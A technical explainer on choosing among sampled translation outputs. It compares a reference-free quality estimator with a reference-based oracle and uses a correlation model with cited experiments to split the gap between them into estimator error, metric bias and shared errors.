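# Selecting among sampled LLM outputs: a reference-free quality estimator against a reference-based oracle, and how much of the gap is proxy error

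## How one output is chosen from many, with and without a reference

Reranking, also called best-of-N selection, is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. The user draws several outputs for the same input, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The practice is now routine in machine translation. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent competitions at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used reranking to choose their output or to build their training data.

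In deployment, the score comes from a quality estimator (QE), a learned model that takes only the input and the output. Researchers' test sentences usually come with a human translation, the reference, so they can instead score every candidate against the reference and pick the highest-scoring one. This second rule is called the "oracle" because it relies on an answer that nobody has in deployment.

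The oracle's pick can never score lower than the estimator's pick on the oracle's own metric, and it usually scores higher. Whether the difference measures the quality that a better estimator would gain depends a good deal on how people produce the scores.

### Why sample at all

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. Sampling builds an output word by word, drawing each next word at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs usually produce different texts. Some outputs in a pool of candidates are better than others, and the best one tends to improve as the pool grows.

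The older approach looks for the most probable output. Exact search is infeasible, so translation systems long used beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs at each step and extends them. Probability is an unreliable guide to quality, however. Earlier work summarised in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes et al., 2022) found that wider beams tend to give worse translations, and that the most probable translation is often the empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) suggests this happens because the model spreads its probability over so many translations that even the most likely ones have very little of it, which makes the top one close to arbitrary.

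*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation. For the German sentence *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*, beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", a word-for-word rendering that makes little sense in English. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". The model's log-probabilities were −2.82 for the first and −18.1 for the second. If these are natural logarithms, the bad translation was more than four million times as probable under the model as the good one.

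The same held across the English–German test set. The human translations were far less probable than the beam search output, but professional translators found only about a fifth as much error in them. For German–English, the human references contained critical errors and were rated slightly worse than the machine translations.

### Four ways to pick

Write x for the input, C for the pool of N candidates, y for a candidate and r for the human reference.

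The **random pick** selects each member of C with equal probability. Its expected score is the average score in C, so it is the baseline the other rules should beat.

**QE reranking** applies the estimator q to each candidate separately:

QE pick = arg max over y in C of q(x, y)

**MBR decoding** (minimum Bayes risk) needs no human reference either, but it uses a metric u that compares two translations. Each candidate takes a turn as the thing under test while the pool's members stand in for references:

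MBR pick = arg max over y in C of (1/N) Σ u(y, y′), summed over all y′ in C

MBR decoding picks the candidate that agrees most with the others. With 512 candidates, this takes 262,144 scorings, compared with 512 for QE reranking, but it gives some protection against outliers. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence, some of which had little to do with the source, and had professional translators rate the chosen outputs from 0 to 6. Beam search averaged 4.47, MBR decoding 4.67, and reranking with two estimators from 2020 and 2021 only 4.05 and 3.44. MBR decoding penalises outliers because they resemble nothing else in the pool, whereas if an estimator misjudges one, nothing else in QE reranking corrects the mistake.

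The **reference oracle** puts the human reference where MBR decoding puts the other candidates:

Oracle pick = arg max over y in C of m(y, r)

Here m is a reference-based metric, and some such metrics take the source x as well.

Scoring a candidate list with an oracle is an old idea. Researchers in speech recognition, and later in statistical machine translation, used it to measure how good the best candidate on a system's list was, and so to find out whether the list or the choice from it was limiting the system.

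### Where the scores come from

The simplest reference-based metrics count overlap. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. chrF does much the same with character sequences. Both give low scores to a correct paraphrase.

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings, most of which WMT has collected. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score a translation from 0 to 100. These ratings are noisy, but they cover nearly 50 language pairs. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error with a category and a severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5, so lower totals are better, and a system that averages 1 makes about one minor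 error per sentence. MQM is the closest the field has to a measurement of true quality, but it is so expensive that only a few language pairs have it.

COMET is the most widely used metric built on such ratings. It uses a pretrained multilingual model to turn the source, the output and the reference each into a vector (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *COMET*). A small network then predicts a score from the output's vector, the reference's vector, and the products and differences of the output's vector with each of the other two. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared error between that prediction and the human rating. The designers left the source's own vector out of the network's input because it added almost nothing in their tests and they judged that the most important information came from the reference.

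The estimator CometKiwi comes from the same framework as COMET. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, first trained it on 657,000 rated translations from WMT with references included, then fine-tuned it on source and translation alone. CometKiwi encodes source and translation together as one sequence, while COMET encodes them separately. The description of reference-free COMET in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as COMET with the reference omitted from its input is therefore a little too simple for CometKiwi. Still, the 2022 versions of the two have the same training pipeline and the same number of parameters (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024, *Don't Rank, Combine!*). They remain a standard pair, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues used COMET-22 for MBR decoding and CometKiwi-22 for QE reranking. An experiment that sets a CometKiwi pick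 against a COMET oracle therefore compares two closely related metrics.

A few other names recur:

- BLEURT is a learned metric that takes the output and the reference, without the source.
- XCOMET, from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, predicts a score and also marks the stretches of text that contain errors, with their severity.
- MetricX is Google's learned metric. Since the version that Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, introduced, one hybrid model can score a translation with or without a reference.

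The hybrid design makes it possible to measure what the reference adds while the rest of the model stays the same. The MetricX-25 team checked how often the model ordered pairs of translations as human raters had. The raters worked from the source and never saw a reference. For English–German, the model agreed with them 55.5% of the time with the reference and 54.8% without it. For Japanese–Chinese, the figures were 57.7% and 56.7%. For English–Spanish, the model did very slightly better without the reference. The reference therefore adds about a percentage point at most when the translations come from different systems. That may not hold for candidates from a single model, which are often more alike and harder to order.

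General-purpose language models can also serve as estimators. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built one by prompting GPT-5.4 for a score, with CometKiwi-22 and XCOMET as baselines. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that reference-based baseline metrics still outperformed such judges on individual segments.

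### A pool of four

The example below uses the German sentence *Der Antrag wurde erst im dritten Anlauf bewilligt*, with the reference "It took three attempts for the application to be approved". Its candidates and numbers are all invented.

| Candidate | QE score | Reference-based score | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The application was only approved on the third attempt. | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0 |
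| B. It took three attempts for the proposal to be approved. | 0.79 | **0.92** | 1 |
| C. The application was approved as early as the third attempt. | **0.87** | 0.80 | 5 |
| D. The application was in the third start approved. | 0.55 | 0.48 | 10 |

A professional translator would pick A. QE reranking picks C, which is fluent and follows the source closely but translates *erst* ("not until") as its opposite. The oracle picks B, which repeats the reference almost word for word but gets one noun slightly wrong.

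The measured gap is the oracle pick's score minus the QE pick's score, both on the oracle's metric, which gives 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. This gap doesn't depend on the MQM column, so it would still be 0.12 if the translators had found C flawless.

A bare gap is also hard to judge for size, because metrics have arbitrary scales. C has 87% of B's score, which sounds like a near miss, but D has more than half of B's score and is barely English. A better yardstick is the share of the oracle's gain over a random pick that QE recovers:

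recovery share = (QE pick − random pick) / (oracle pick − random pick)

The pool's average on the reference-based metric is 0.76, so the share is (0.80 − 0.76) / (0.92 − 0.76), or 25%. A share of 1 means QE does as well as the oracle on the oracle's metric, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative share means it does worse than chance. Over a test set, it is better to average the three scores before dividing, because a pool of near-identical candidates has a denominator close to zero.

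Evaluating a selector requires comparing it with both random choice and the oracle. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis sampled five English–German translations per sentence from the language model Llama2-7B. CometKiwi's picks scored 82.7 on COMET-22, 4.2 points above the 78.5 for random picks. Without the oracle's score on the same samples, we cannot tell how much higher CometKiwi could have scored.

In the invented pool, the QE pick beats the average candidate on the reference-based metric but is worse than average on MQM, with 5 points against a mean of 4.

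### When the score rises and the translation gets worse

Something similar happened in the experiments of Fernandes and colleagues, who did much to bring learned metrics into the choice of output after earlier work on reranking and MBR decoding had mostly optimised overlap metrics such as BLEU. They compared QE reranking, MBR decoding and combinations of the two on four datasets, with up to 200 candidates per sentence and an oracle as the upper bound. They then asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5.

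Reranking with COMET-QE, a reference-free relative of COMET, gave higher COMET scores than beam search on all four datasets but lower human ratings, though on one dataset the ratings fell by only 0.01. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the average human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. An MQM evaluation of the same language pair found 80 critical errors in the reranked translations and 49 in the beam search output. BLEU also fell, from 23.9 to 20.3, so in this case it agreed with the human ratings, despite the good reasons to distrust it as an overlap metric.

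Reranking itself was not the problem. The same team also combined four estimators with the model's own probability, tuning the weights on held-out data to raise COMET. The English–Russian human rating was then 3.65, level with beam search, and the MQM result was significantly better. Estimators have since improved, and Vernikos and Popescu-Belis cite later work in which QE reranking beats beam search. But the scores are still a concern. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and says that a human evaluation will replace it.

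The evidence allows three interpretations of the measured gap, and all three can be true of the same pool.

- **The estimator is wrong.** The oracle's pick really is the better translation, and the gap is proxy error: quality lost because the estimator ranked the candidates badly.
- **The oracle is biased toward its reference.** The oracle's pick scores higher largely because its wording happens to resemble the one reference, and a good translator might see no difference between the two picks or prefer the estimator's.
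- **Related metrics share mistakes, and selection exploits them.** Choosing the top scorer favours candidates that the metric overrates, so the scores of both picks can exceed their true quality, and the gap between them may come out too large or too small.

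## What a gap between the two picks can and cannot show

Replacing the quality estimator with a flawless one would affect the measured gap differently under each of the three readings. If the estimator's errors cause the whole gap, it would vanish. If the oracle is biased toward its reference, some of the gap would remain. If the two scores share errors, the gap could even grow, because a flawless estimator would no longer make the same errors as the oracle.

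A small statistical model shows how large these effects can be. Its parts are standard results, but the combination and the worked numbers are this report's own, and they describe an idealised pool, not a measured one.

### Three correlations

Each candidate that the language model might produce for a given input has a true quality q, a score m from the reference-based metric and a score s from the quality estimator. We standardize each of the three by subtracting its average over all these candidates and dividing by its standard deviation, so a candidate with q = 1 is one standard deviation better than the average for that input. We also assume that the three are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the expected value of any one changes linearly with the others.

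Three correlations now describe the whole situation:

- a, between m and q, is how well the reference-based metric tracks true quality.
- b, between s and q, is how well the quality estimator tracks it.
- c, between s and m, is how closely the two scores agree with each other.

The scores alone are enough to compute c. Finding a or b requires human ratings or some other stand-in for true quality, which the measured gap does not include.

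We now draw N candidates and keep the one with the highest s. Let E be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A University of Washington table gives E as 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. The best of 16 candidates therefore scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average on whichever score is used to select it.

True quality rises by less. Under the model, q = b·s + √(1 − b²)·z, where z is the part of a candidate's quality that the estimator misses. Because z is independent of s, it still averages zero among candidates chosen for a high s, so the pick's expected true quality is bE. The same reasoning gives cE for the pick's expected score on the oracle's metric, and it works for the other selection rules too.

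| Selection rule | Average gain in true quality | Average gain on the oracle's metric |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 0 |
| QE reranking | bE | cE |
| Reference oracle | aE | E |
| Perfect selector (chooses by q itself) | E | aE |

The general form is a lemma by David and Galambos, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates. Psychologists studying selection tests had the main idea earlier. In *A new coefficient*, Brogden (1949) says he had already shown that a correlation can serve as a direct index of "selective efficiency", which is the same quantity as the recovery share (the gain over random selection divided by the gain from perfect selection).

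### Three losses that are easy to confuse

On the oracle's metric, the oracle gains E and QE reranking gains cE, where c is the recovery share. QE reranking therefore seems to miss a fraction 1 − c of the oracle's gain.

A user cares about true quality, where the oracle gains only aE and QE reranking gains bE. QE reranking therefore loses a share 1 − b/a of the oracle's gain in true quality. Relative to a perfect selector, the share lost is 1 − b, which is proxy error in the full sense because it includes all of the gain available in the pool that QE reranking missed.

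Suppose that each input has 16 candidates and that the two scores make unrelated errors. Suppose also that a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so the reference makes the metric somewhat better than the estimator. Spearman's 1904 formula then gives c, the correlation between the two scores. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) explains that the correlation between two noisy measurements equals the correlation between their targets, multiplied by each measurement's correlation with its own target. Both scores have the same target, so the first factor is 1 and c = ab = 0.30.

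| Loss | Formula | Share | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's gain that seems lost, on the oracle's metric | 1 − c | 70% | 1.24 |
| True quality lost relative to the oracle | 1 − b/a | 17% | 0.18 |
| True quality lost relative to a perfect selector | 1 − b | 50% | 0.88 |

A paper could correctly report a recovery share of 30% for this estimator, but it would be wrong to conclude that users are missing 70% of the available quality or that a reference would get them that 70%. The oracle's pick scores 1.24 standard deviations higher than the estimator's pick on the oracle's own metric, but its true quality is only 0.18 higher, so the metric exaggerates the gap about sevenfold.

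All of these figures are averages over many inputs, and individual picks vary a lot. By the same lemma, the true quality of a single QE pick has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, so roughly one QE pick in six would be worse than the model's average candidate.

In this model, the number of candidates cancels out of all three shares, so a larger pool widens the measured gap but leaves the shares unchanged. Real estimators sometimes do worse than the model predicts as the pool grows.

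Working backwards from the gap is harder. Say an experiment finds a recovery share of 30% and the errors are known to be independent. Any a and b whose product is 0.30 fit that result:

| a (metric) | b (estimator) | Lost relative to the oracle | Lost relative to a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | −233% | 0% |

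A negative loss means the estimator's pick is truly better than the oracle's. The experiment can't distinguish the first row, where the metric is perfect and the estimator is poor, from the last, where the reverse is true.

The two middle rows are closer to what researchers find in translation. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations between metric scores and MQM ratings among translations of the same English–German source. The correlation was 0.46 for COMET and 0.41 for CometKiwi, while for MetricX-23 it was 0.45 with a reference and 0.47 without one. These are rank correlations across different systems' outputs, so they are only a rough guide to samples from one model. If we took them at face value as a and b, CometKiwi would be 11% behind a COMET oracle in true quality, and reference-free MetricX would be 4%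 ahead of a MetricX oracle. Both reference-free estimators would still lose more than half of what a perfect selector could gain.

### Splitting the gap between the metric and the estimator

With independent errors, a little algebra divides the seeming loss into two parts:

1 − ab = (1 − a) + a(1 − b)

In the worked example, this is 0.70 = 0.40 + 0.30. A perfect estimator would remove the 0.30 but leave the 0.40. It would choose by true quality, but the oracle's metric follows true quality only to degree a, so the estimator's picks would gain only aE on that metric and would still appear to lose 40% of the oracle's gain.

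That 0.40 covers every way the metric departs from true quality. These include a preference for the reference's wording, but the metric may also miss a mistranslated number or reward a fluent sentence that has the wrong meaning. The model can estimate the metric's total error but not how much of it is reference bias.

It is tempting to call the remaining 0.30 the estimator's share of the blame, which would make proxy error 43% of the gap. But suppose that someone repairs the metric first. With a = 1, the seeming loss falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and all of the 0.50 that remains is the estimator's doing:

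1 − ab = (1 − b) + b(1 − a) = 0.50 + 0.20

Proxy error is now 71% of the same gap, and both calculations are correct. Repairing only the estimator removes 0.30 of the gap, and repairing only the metric removes 0.20. The remaining 0.20 disappears only when both are repaired, so it is counted under whichever fault is repaired last.

Financial analysts face the same difficulty when they divide a portfolio's profit among exchange rates, interest rates and other causes. Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022), in *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, explain that if you change one factor at a time and leave each change in place, the parts add up to the total but depend on the order of the changes. If you reset each factor before changing the next, the order no longer matters, but the parts generally don't add up to the total. The Shapley decomposition, which averages over all the orders, avoids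 both problems. Here it would assign 0.40 to the estimator and 0.30 to the metric, or 57% and 43%.

Averaging the two orders is a fair convention, but it adds no information about the translations, and for most purposes one of the orders is the relevant one. A team that will keep reporting results on the oracle's metric can expect a gain of at most 0.30 from a better estimator. For a team that wants better translations, the relevant figure is 0.50, because 1 − b is also the share of attainable true quality that the estimator misses.

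### When the two scores share mistakes

Everything so far assumed unrelated errors. That is a generous assumption for COMET and CometKiwi, which have the same training pipeline, although the measured evidence on shared errors needs its own discussion. To add them to the model, write each score as a part that follows true quality and a part that doesn't:

m = a·q + √(1 − a²)·e₁

s = b·q + √(1 − b²)·e₂

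If the error terms e₁ and e₂ have a correlation of d, the correlation between the scores becomes

c = ab + d·√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a still at 0.6 and b at 0.5, setting d = 0.5 gives c = 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.87, or about 0.65. The seeming loss halves from 70% to 35%, but true quality does not change. The estimator's picks are still 0.88 standard deviations better than random ones, the oracle's are still 1.06 better, and a perfect selector would still reach 1.77. Each additional 0.1 of error correlation lowers the seeming loss by about seven percentage points without improving the outputs users receive.

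A perfect estimator has no errors in common with the oracle. Its picks would gain 0.6E on the oracle's metric, less than the flawed estimator's 0.65E. Switching to it would double the gain in true quality, from 0.88 to 1.77 standard deviations, but reduce the gain on the oracle's metric from 1.14 to 1.06. A team that judged the change by that metric would reject it. With these values of a and b, the flawed estimator scores higher than the perfect one on the oracle's metric whenever d exceeds 0.43.

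When the estimator and the metric share errors, proxy error also can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage of the gap. Repairing the estimator first now widens the apparent loss from 0.35 to 0.40, so the estimator's share is −13%. Repairing the metric first widens the loss to 0.50, all of it due to the estimator, so the share is 141%. The Shapley average of the two shares is 64%, which looks ordinary enough that a reader who saw only that figure would not notice the problem.

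For any three quantities, two of the correlations limit the third, so c can differ from ab by at most √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) states this bound in general form. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, c can lie anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99, so the same pair of selectors, with the same true quality, could show an apparent loss anywhere from less than 1% to 139%. A loss near 139% requires the metric and the estimator to err in opposite directions, for instance if the metric gives higher scores to the reference's unusual phrasing and the estimator gives lower scores to unusual phrasing.

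A small measured gap is therefore poor evidence of a good estimator unless there is independent reason to think d is low. A large gap does not clearly show that the estimator is bad, because a weak metric produces one just as easily.

### How well the selection formula holds

The model relies on the claim that selecting by a score raises true quality by the correlation between the two times the expected maximum. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for normal variables and check it by simulation. They drew pairs of normal numbers with a chosen correlation, one for true reward and one for the score, then picked the pair with the highest score and recorded its true reward. With 20,000 trials per setting, the average was never more than 0.011 standard deviations from the formula. Selecting among N = 4,096 candidates by a score with a correlation of 0.5 achieved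 50.2% of the possible gain. A rerun with 100,000 trials per setting and up to 16,384 candidates stayed within 0.007 standard deviations of the formula.

The simulated numbers were normal by construction, so this confirms the algebra but does not show whether real candidates behave the same way. In the same paper, they often did not. On a task of writing small programs, where running a program reveals its true reward, a learned score with a correlation of about 0.50 realised only 0.32 of the value of perfect selection at N = 4,096. Language models that judged code without running it deviated in the other direction, with a correlation of about 0.12 and a realised value of 0.74 at N = 32.

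The second discrepancy is smaller than it looks. The measure behind both figures equals 1 when there is only one candidate, so it evidently divides one pick's reward by the other's without subtracting the reward of a random pick. If most of the sampled code passes most of its tests, a judge that chose at random would score well on this measure. The 0.74 is therefore not a recovery share, and comparing it with a correlation of 0.12 overstates the formula's failure. For the small programs, the same correction makes the formula fit worse, because the true recovery share must be below 0.32.

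Reddy M and Karmakar also propose a correction. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the estimator's scale changes the ordinary correlation but not the pick. They therefore estimated the correlation from ranks and combined it with the actual distribution of rewards. For the code judges, this predicted the realised value with a median error of 4%, whereas the ordinary correlation had missed by 79 percentage points. On the small programs, the corrected prediction was still off by about 0.14, because the learned score's mistakes followed patterns that no single correlation can describe.

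Chatbot answers provide a more direct test of the link between c and the recovery share. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had five language models score candidate answers to about 500 prompts, and compared their choices with the answers that had the highest stored reference scores. The reference scores serve as m. Under the formula, the recovery share should equal the correlation between the models' scores and the reference scores within each prompt's candidates.

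| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge is within six percentage points of the prediction, which is close for a formula that does not account for the shape of the score distribution. The test gives no information about a or b, because the stored scores are themselves only a proxy for quality.

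### When the assumptions fail

**Normality.** *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots the rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts against a normal curve and finds systematic departures, particularly in the tails, where the selected responses lie. By Brogden's account, the formula doesn't need joint normality, only that the two distributions have similar shapes and that the expected value of one changes linearly with the other. Heavy-tailed errors, which give a few candidates wildly inflated scores, violate even this weaker condition, and they do more damage as the pool grows.

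Translation quality also has a ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues report that professional raters found no errors in 25% of one set of English–German translations and in over 60% of a set of chat translations. If a quarter of a model's candidates were flawless, a pool of 16 would contain about four, and a perfect selector could do no better than pick any one of them. The oracle and the estimator might pick different flawless translations, and there would still be a measured gap because the metric would score one wording higher than the other.

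Coarse scores cause a related problem. In Landesberg's main experiment, which had 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, the judge GPT-5 scored candidates from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs, so the choice was often left to chance. The recovery share was 21% and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. When the judge compared candidates two at a time, the correlation rose to 0.36 and the recovery share rose to 51%, far more than the formula allows. The 51% figure is tentative because almost no prompt had a complete set of comparisons.

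**Independent candidates.** Samples from one model tend to resemble each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the effective number of samples as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between draws, so 16 samples with ρ = 0.2 count as four independent ones. This correction is right for averaging but too severe for picking a maximum. If all the candidates for an input are good because the input is easy, that shared advantage cancels when a selector compares them. Measuring quality relative to the input's average already removes it.

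Near-duplicate candidates can make the gap in raw metric points much smaller without any improvement in the estimator. If sixteen candidates consist of four texts, each repeated four times, there are only four distinct choices, so E falls from 1.77 to 1.03 and every gain in the model shrinks by about 42%. The three loss shares stay the same because E appears in both the numerator and denominator of each.

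The assumption of **one correlation for every input** is the one an experimenter is most likely to break without noticing, because the easiest correlation to compute mixes all the inputs together. Landesberg's main judge had a correlation of 0.47 across the whole dataset but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Given those shares, agreement about which of a prompt's candidates was better contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers, which does not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. In a pilot with 24 prompts and repeated samples from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the recovery share was 2%.

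Averaging the within-input correlations is better but can still mislead, because inputs with more varied candidates account for more of the attainable quality. For example, suppose the estimator has b = 0.8 on half the inputs, where candidate quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, and b = 0.2 on the other half, where the standard deviation is 1.8 on the same scale. The average correlation is 0.5, but the estimator recovers only (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8) / (0.2 + 1.8), or 26%, of the attainable quality.

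Independent errors can also appear correlated when both scores are more accurate on some inputs than on others. Suppose a = b = 0.9 on half the inputs, and a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 on the rest, with equally varied candidates for every input and fully independent errors. The averages are a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, as in the worked example, but c averages (0.81 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.42 instead of 0.30. Putting those three averages into the formula for c would give an error correlation of about 0.17, when the true value is 0.

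## The case that the gap is mostly the quality estimator's error

A translator who writes a reference has already solved the hard parts of the sentence. If a German word has two meanings, the reference shows which one fits, and a metric can check a candidate by comparing two English texts. An estimator has no reference, so it may misinterpret the German word. On this view, the oracle's pick scores higher because it is the better translation, and a good enough estimator would pick it too.

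This explanation requires that the estimator's scores follow true quality poorly (a low b) and that the reference-based metric follows it well (a high a). There is plenty of evidence that b is low, at least for the older estimators that many experiments rely on, but much less evidence that a is high.

### An estimator as a second translation model

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to distrust estimators. Like a translation model, an estimator assigns a score to every possible output for an input, using no other information. It is therefore mathematically a translation model too, and its highest-scoring output is in effect its own translation, though finding that output may be impractical. The argument does not apply to a reference-based metric, which also uses a human translation that no translation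 model has when it translates.

If this is right, an estimator should give high scores to outputs that resemble its own translation and lower scores to better outputs that differ from it. The clearest examples come from Prism-src, which scores an output by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model. One test sentence says that a man is not ill but has *einen mächtigen Kater*. *Kater* means both "cat" and "hangover". The human translation, with "quite a hangover", scored −1.6, while a version with "one powerful cat" scored higher, at −0.4.

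Deutsch and colleagues also tested the idea on whole translation systems. They took the highest-scoring output they could find for each estimator and used it as a stand-in reference. They then measured how closely each system's translations resembled it with BERTScore, which compares texts through the word representations of a pretrained language model. Across systems, this resemblance had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. The result fits the theory but doesn't show that the estimators were wrong, because some of that correlation would appear with any decent translation as the reference, since good systems produce output that resembles other good translations.

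Their reranking experiment is closer to the selection problem. They ran beam search with a translation model that Facebook had entered at WMT in 2019, kept all the finished outputs, and chose the one with the highest COMET-QE score. For German–English, the chosen outputs averaged 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% above the best system in that year's competition and far above the human references. But outputs optimised this way were often only average or worse on BLEURT, which uses the reference.

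Deutsch and colleagues judged these picks with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much. Their result is therefore a disagreement between two kinds of metric, like the measured gap, and it could have any of the same three causes.

The theoretical argument also proves less than it seems to. A professional translator doing an MQM evaluation sees only the source and the output, so by the same reasoning the translator is a translation model, and so is an estimator that never makes a mistake. The fact that an estimator depends only on the source and the output therefore does not limit b.

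The estimator's knowledge does limit b. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the model that fills the pool usually takes *Kater* for a cat, an estimator with the same gap in its knowledge will give low scores to the few candidates that get it right, and more sampling won't help. Scoring against a human reference would correct this. This seems to be the best argument for using a reference, but it is stronger for some estimators than for others. Deutsch and colleagues expect less trouble from COMET-QE than from Prism-src, because COMET-QE learned from human ratings, including ratings of human translations. They also discuss an earlier analysis that found no sign that Prism-src ranks systems too high when their output resembles its own.

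### What happened when people rated the picks

Human ratings, which Deutsch and colleagues lacked, are available for Freitag and colleagues' English–German reranking experiment with 1,000 samples per sentence. The experiment used two estimators, COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, which had been the best in WMT's two most recent evaluations. The table shows the estimators' scores beside the human ratings.

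| Output | COMET-QE-20 score | COMET-QE-21 score | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | – |
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Picks by COMET-QE-20 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Picks by COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Both estimators showed a clear and large proxy error. They scored both sets of picks above the human translation, but the raters put the picks below beam search, which was far worse than the human translation.

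Freitag and colleagues found crucial errors among the translations QE reranking picked, including some translations unrelated to the source. They attribute these partly to the pool, which contained bad samples that MBR decoding could spot as outliers but QE reranking could not. The metric used for MBR decoding was also better prepared for very bad translations, because the developers of that version of BLEURT had added random sentence pairs to its training data for that purpose.

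Comparing candidates with each other only partly protects a selector from a weak pool. When Freitag and colleagues drew the candidates from a translation model about a quarter of the size, human raters gave MBR decoding, which does compare candidates, a lower score than beam search (3.55 against 4.31). This result supports the part of the diagnosis that attributes the problem to the samples.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since few people would rerank 1,000 unfiltered samples with such old estimators. It also lacks ratings of a random sample and of the oracle's pick, which a study of the gap would need. Beam search is much harder to beat than a random sample from such a pool, so an estimator could achieve much of the possible improvement over a random sample and still lose to beam search.

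The same data even contain a hint that a was well below 1. The newer version of BLEURT scored COMET-QE-20's picks at 39.8 and COMET-QE-21's at 63.1, the reverse of the human raters' order. The other four reference-based metrics in the comparison ranked the two in the same order as the raters.

### How much a reference helps

WMT's annual evaluation of metrics gives a more recent and much broader measure of a and b. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, whose subtitle includes the words "References Still Help", reports the 2025 results. For each of 14 language pairs with references, the organisers collected translations from around 20 systems and had people rate them. They then checked how often each metric put two translations of the same source segment in the same order as the raters, or predicted a tie when the raters had given equal scores.

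Three pairs of entries show the effect of the reference. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are closely related, while the other two pairs each compare versions of one system. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Evaluator | With reference | Without reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 | 53.9% | 48.4% | 5.5 points |
| TASER | 54.9% | 49.9% | 5.0 points |
| MetricX-25 | 53.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 points |

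The organisers included a control metric that uses only the source. It gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only when the raters scored two translations equally, which happened 19.3% of the time. For comparison, random guessing that never predicted a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% overall. CometKiwi-22 was only eight points better than that, and slightly worse than a second control, which uses the translation without the source or the reference and reached 49.4%. This is some of the strongest evidence for blaming the estimator, because many of the experiments that report a gap use CometKiwi-22.

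A standard result for normal variables turns such percentages into rough correlations. If a score has correlation r with quality, the chance that it orders a random pair correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If we leave out the 19.3% of pairs that are tied and assume that the metrics produced no ties, r is about 0.50 for both COMET-22 and MetricX-25 with a reference, 0.45 for MetricX-25 without a reference, and 0.31 for CometKiwi-22. By the formula 1 − b/a, where a is the oracle's r and b is the estimator's, selecting with CometKiwi would lose about 39% of the gain in true quality from selecting with a COMET oracle. Selecting with reference-free MetricX would lose about 10% of the gain from a MetricX oracle. Noise in the human ratings shrinks a and b by the same factor, so it should not affect these percentages much.

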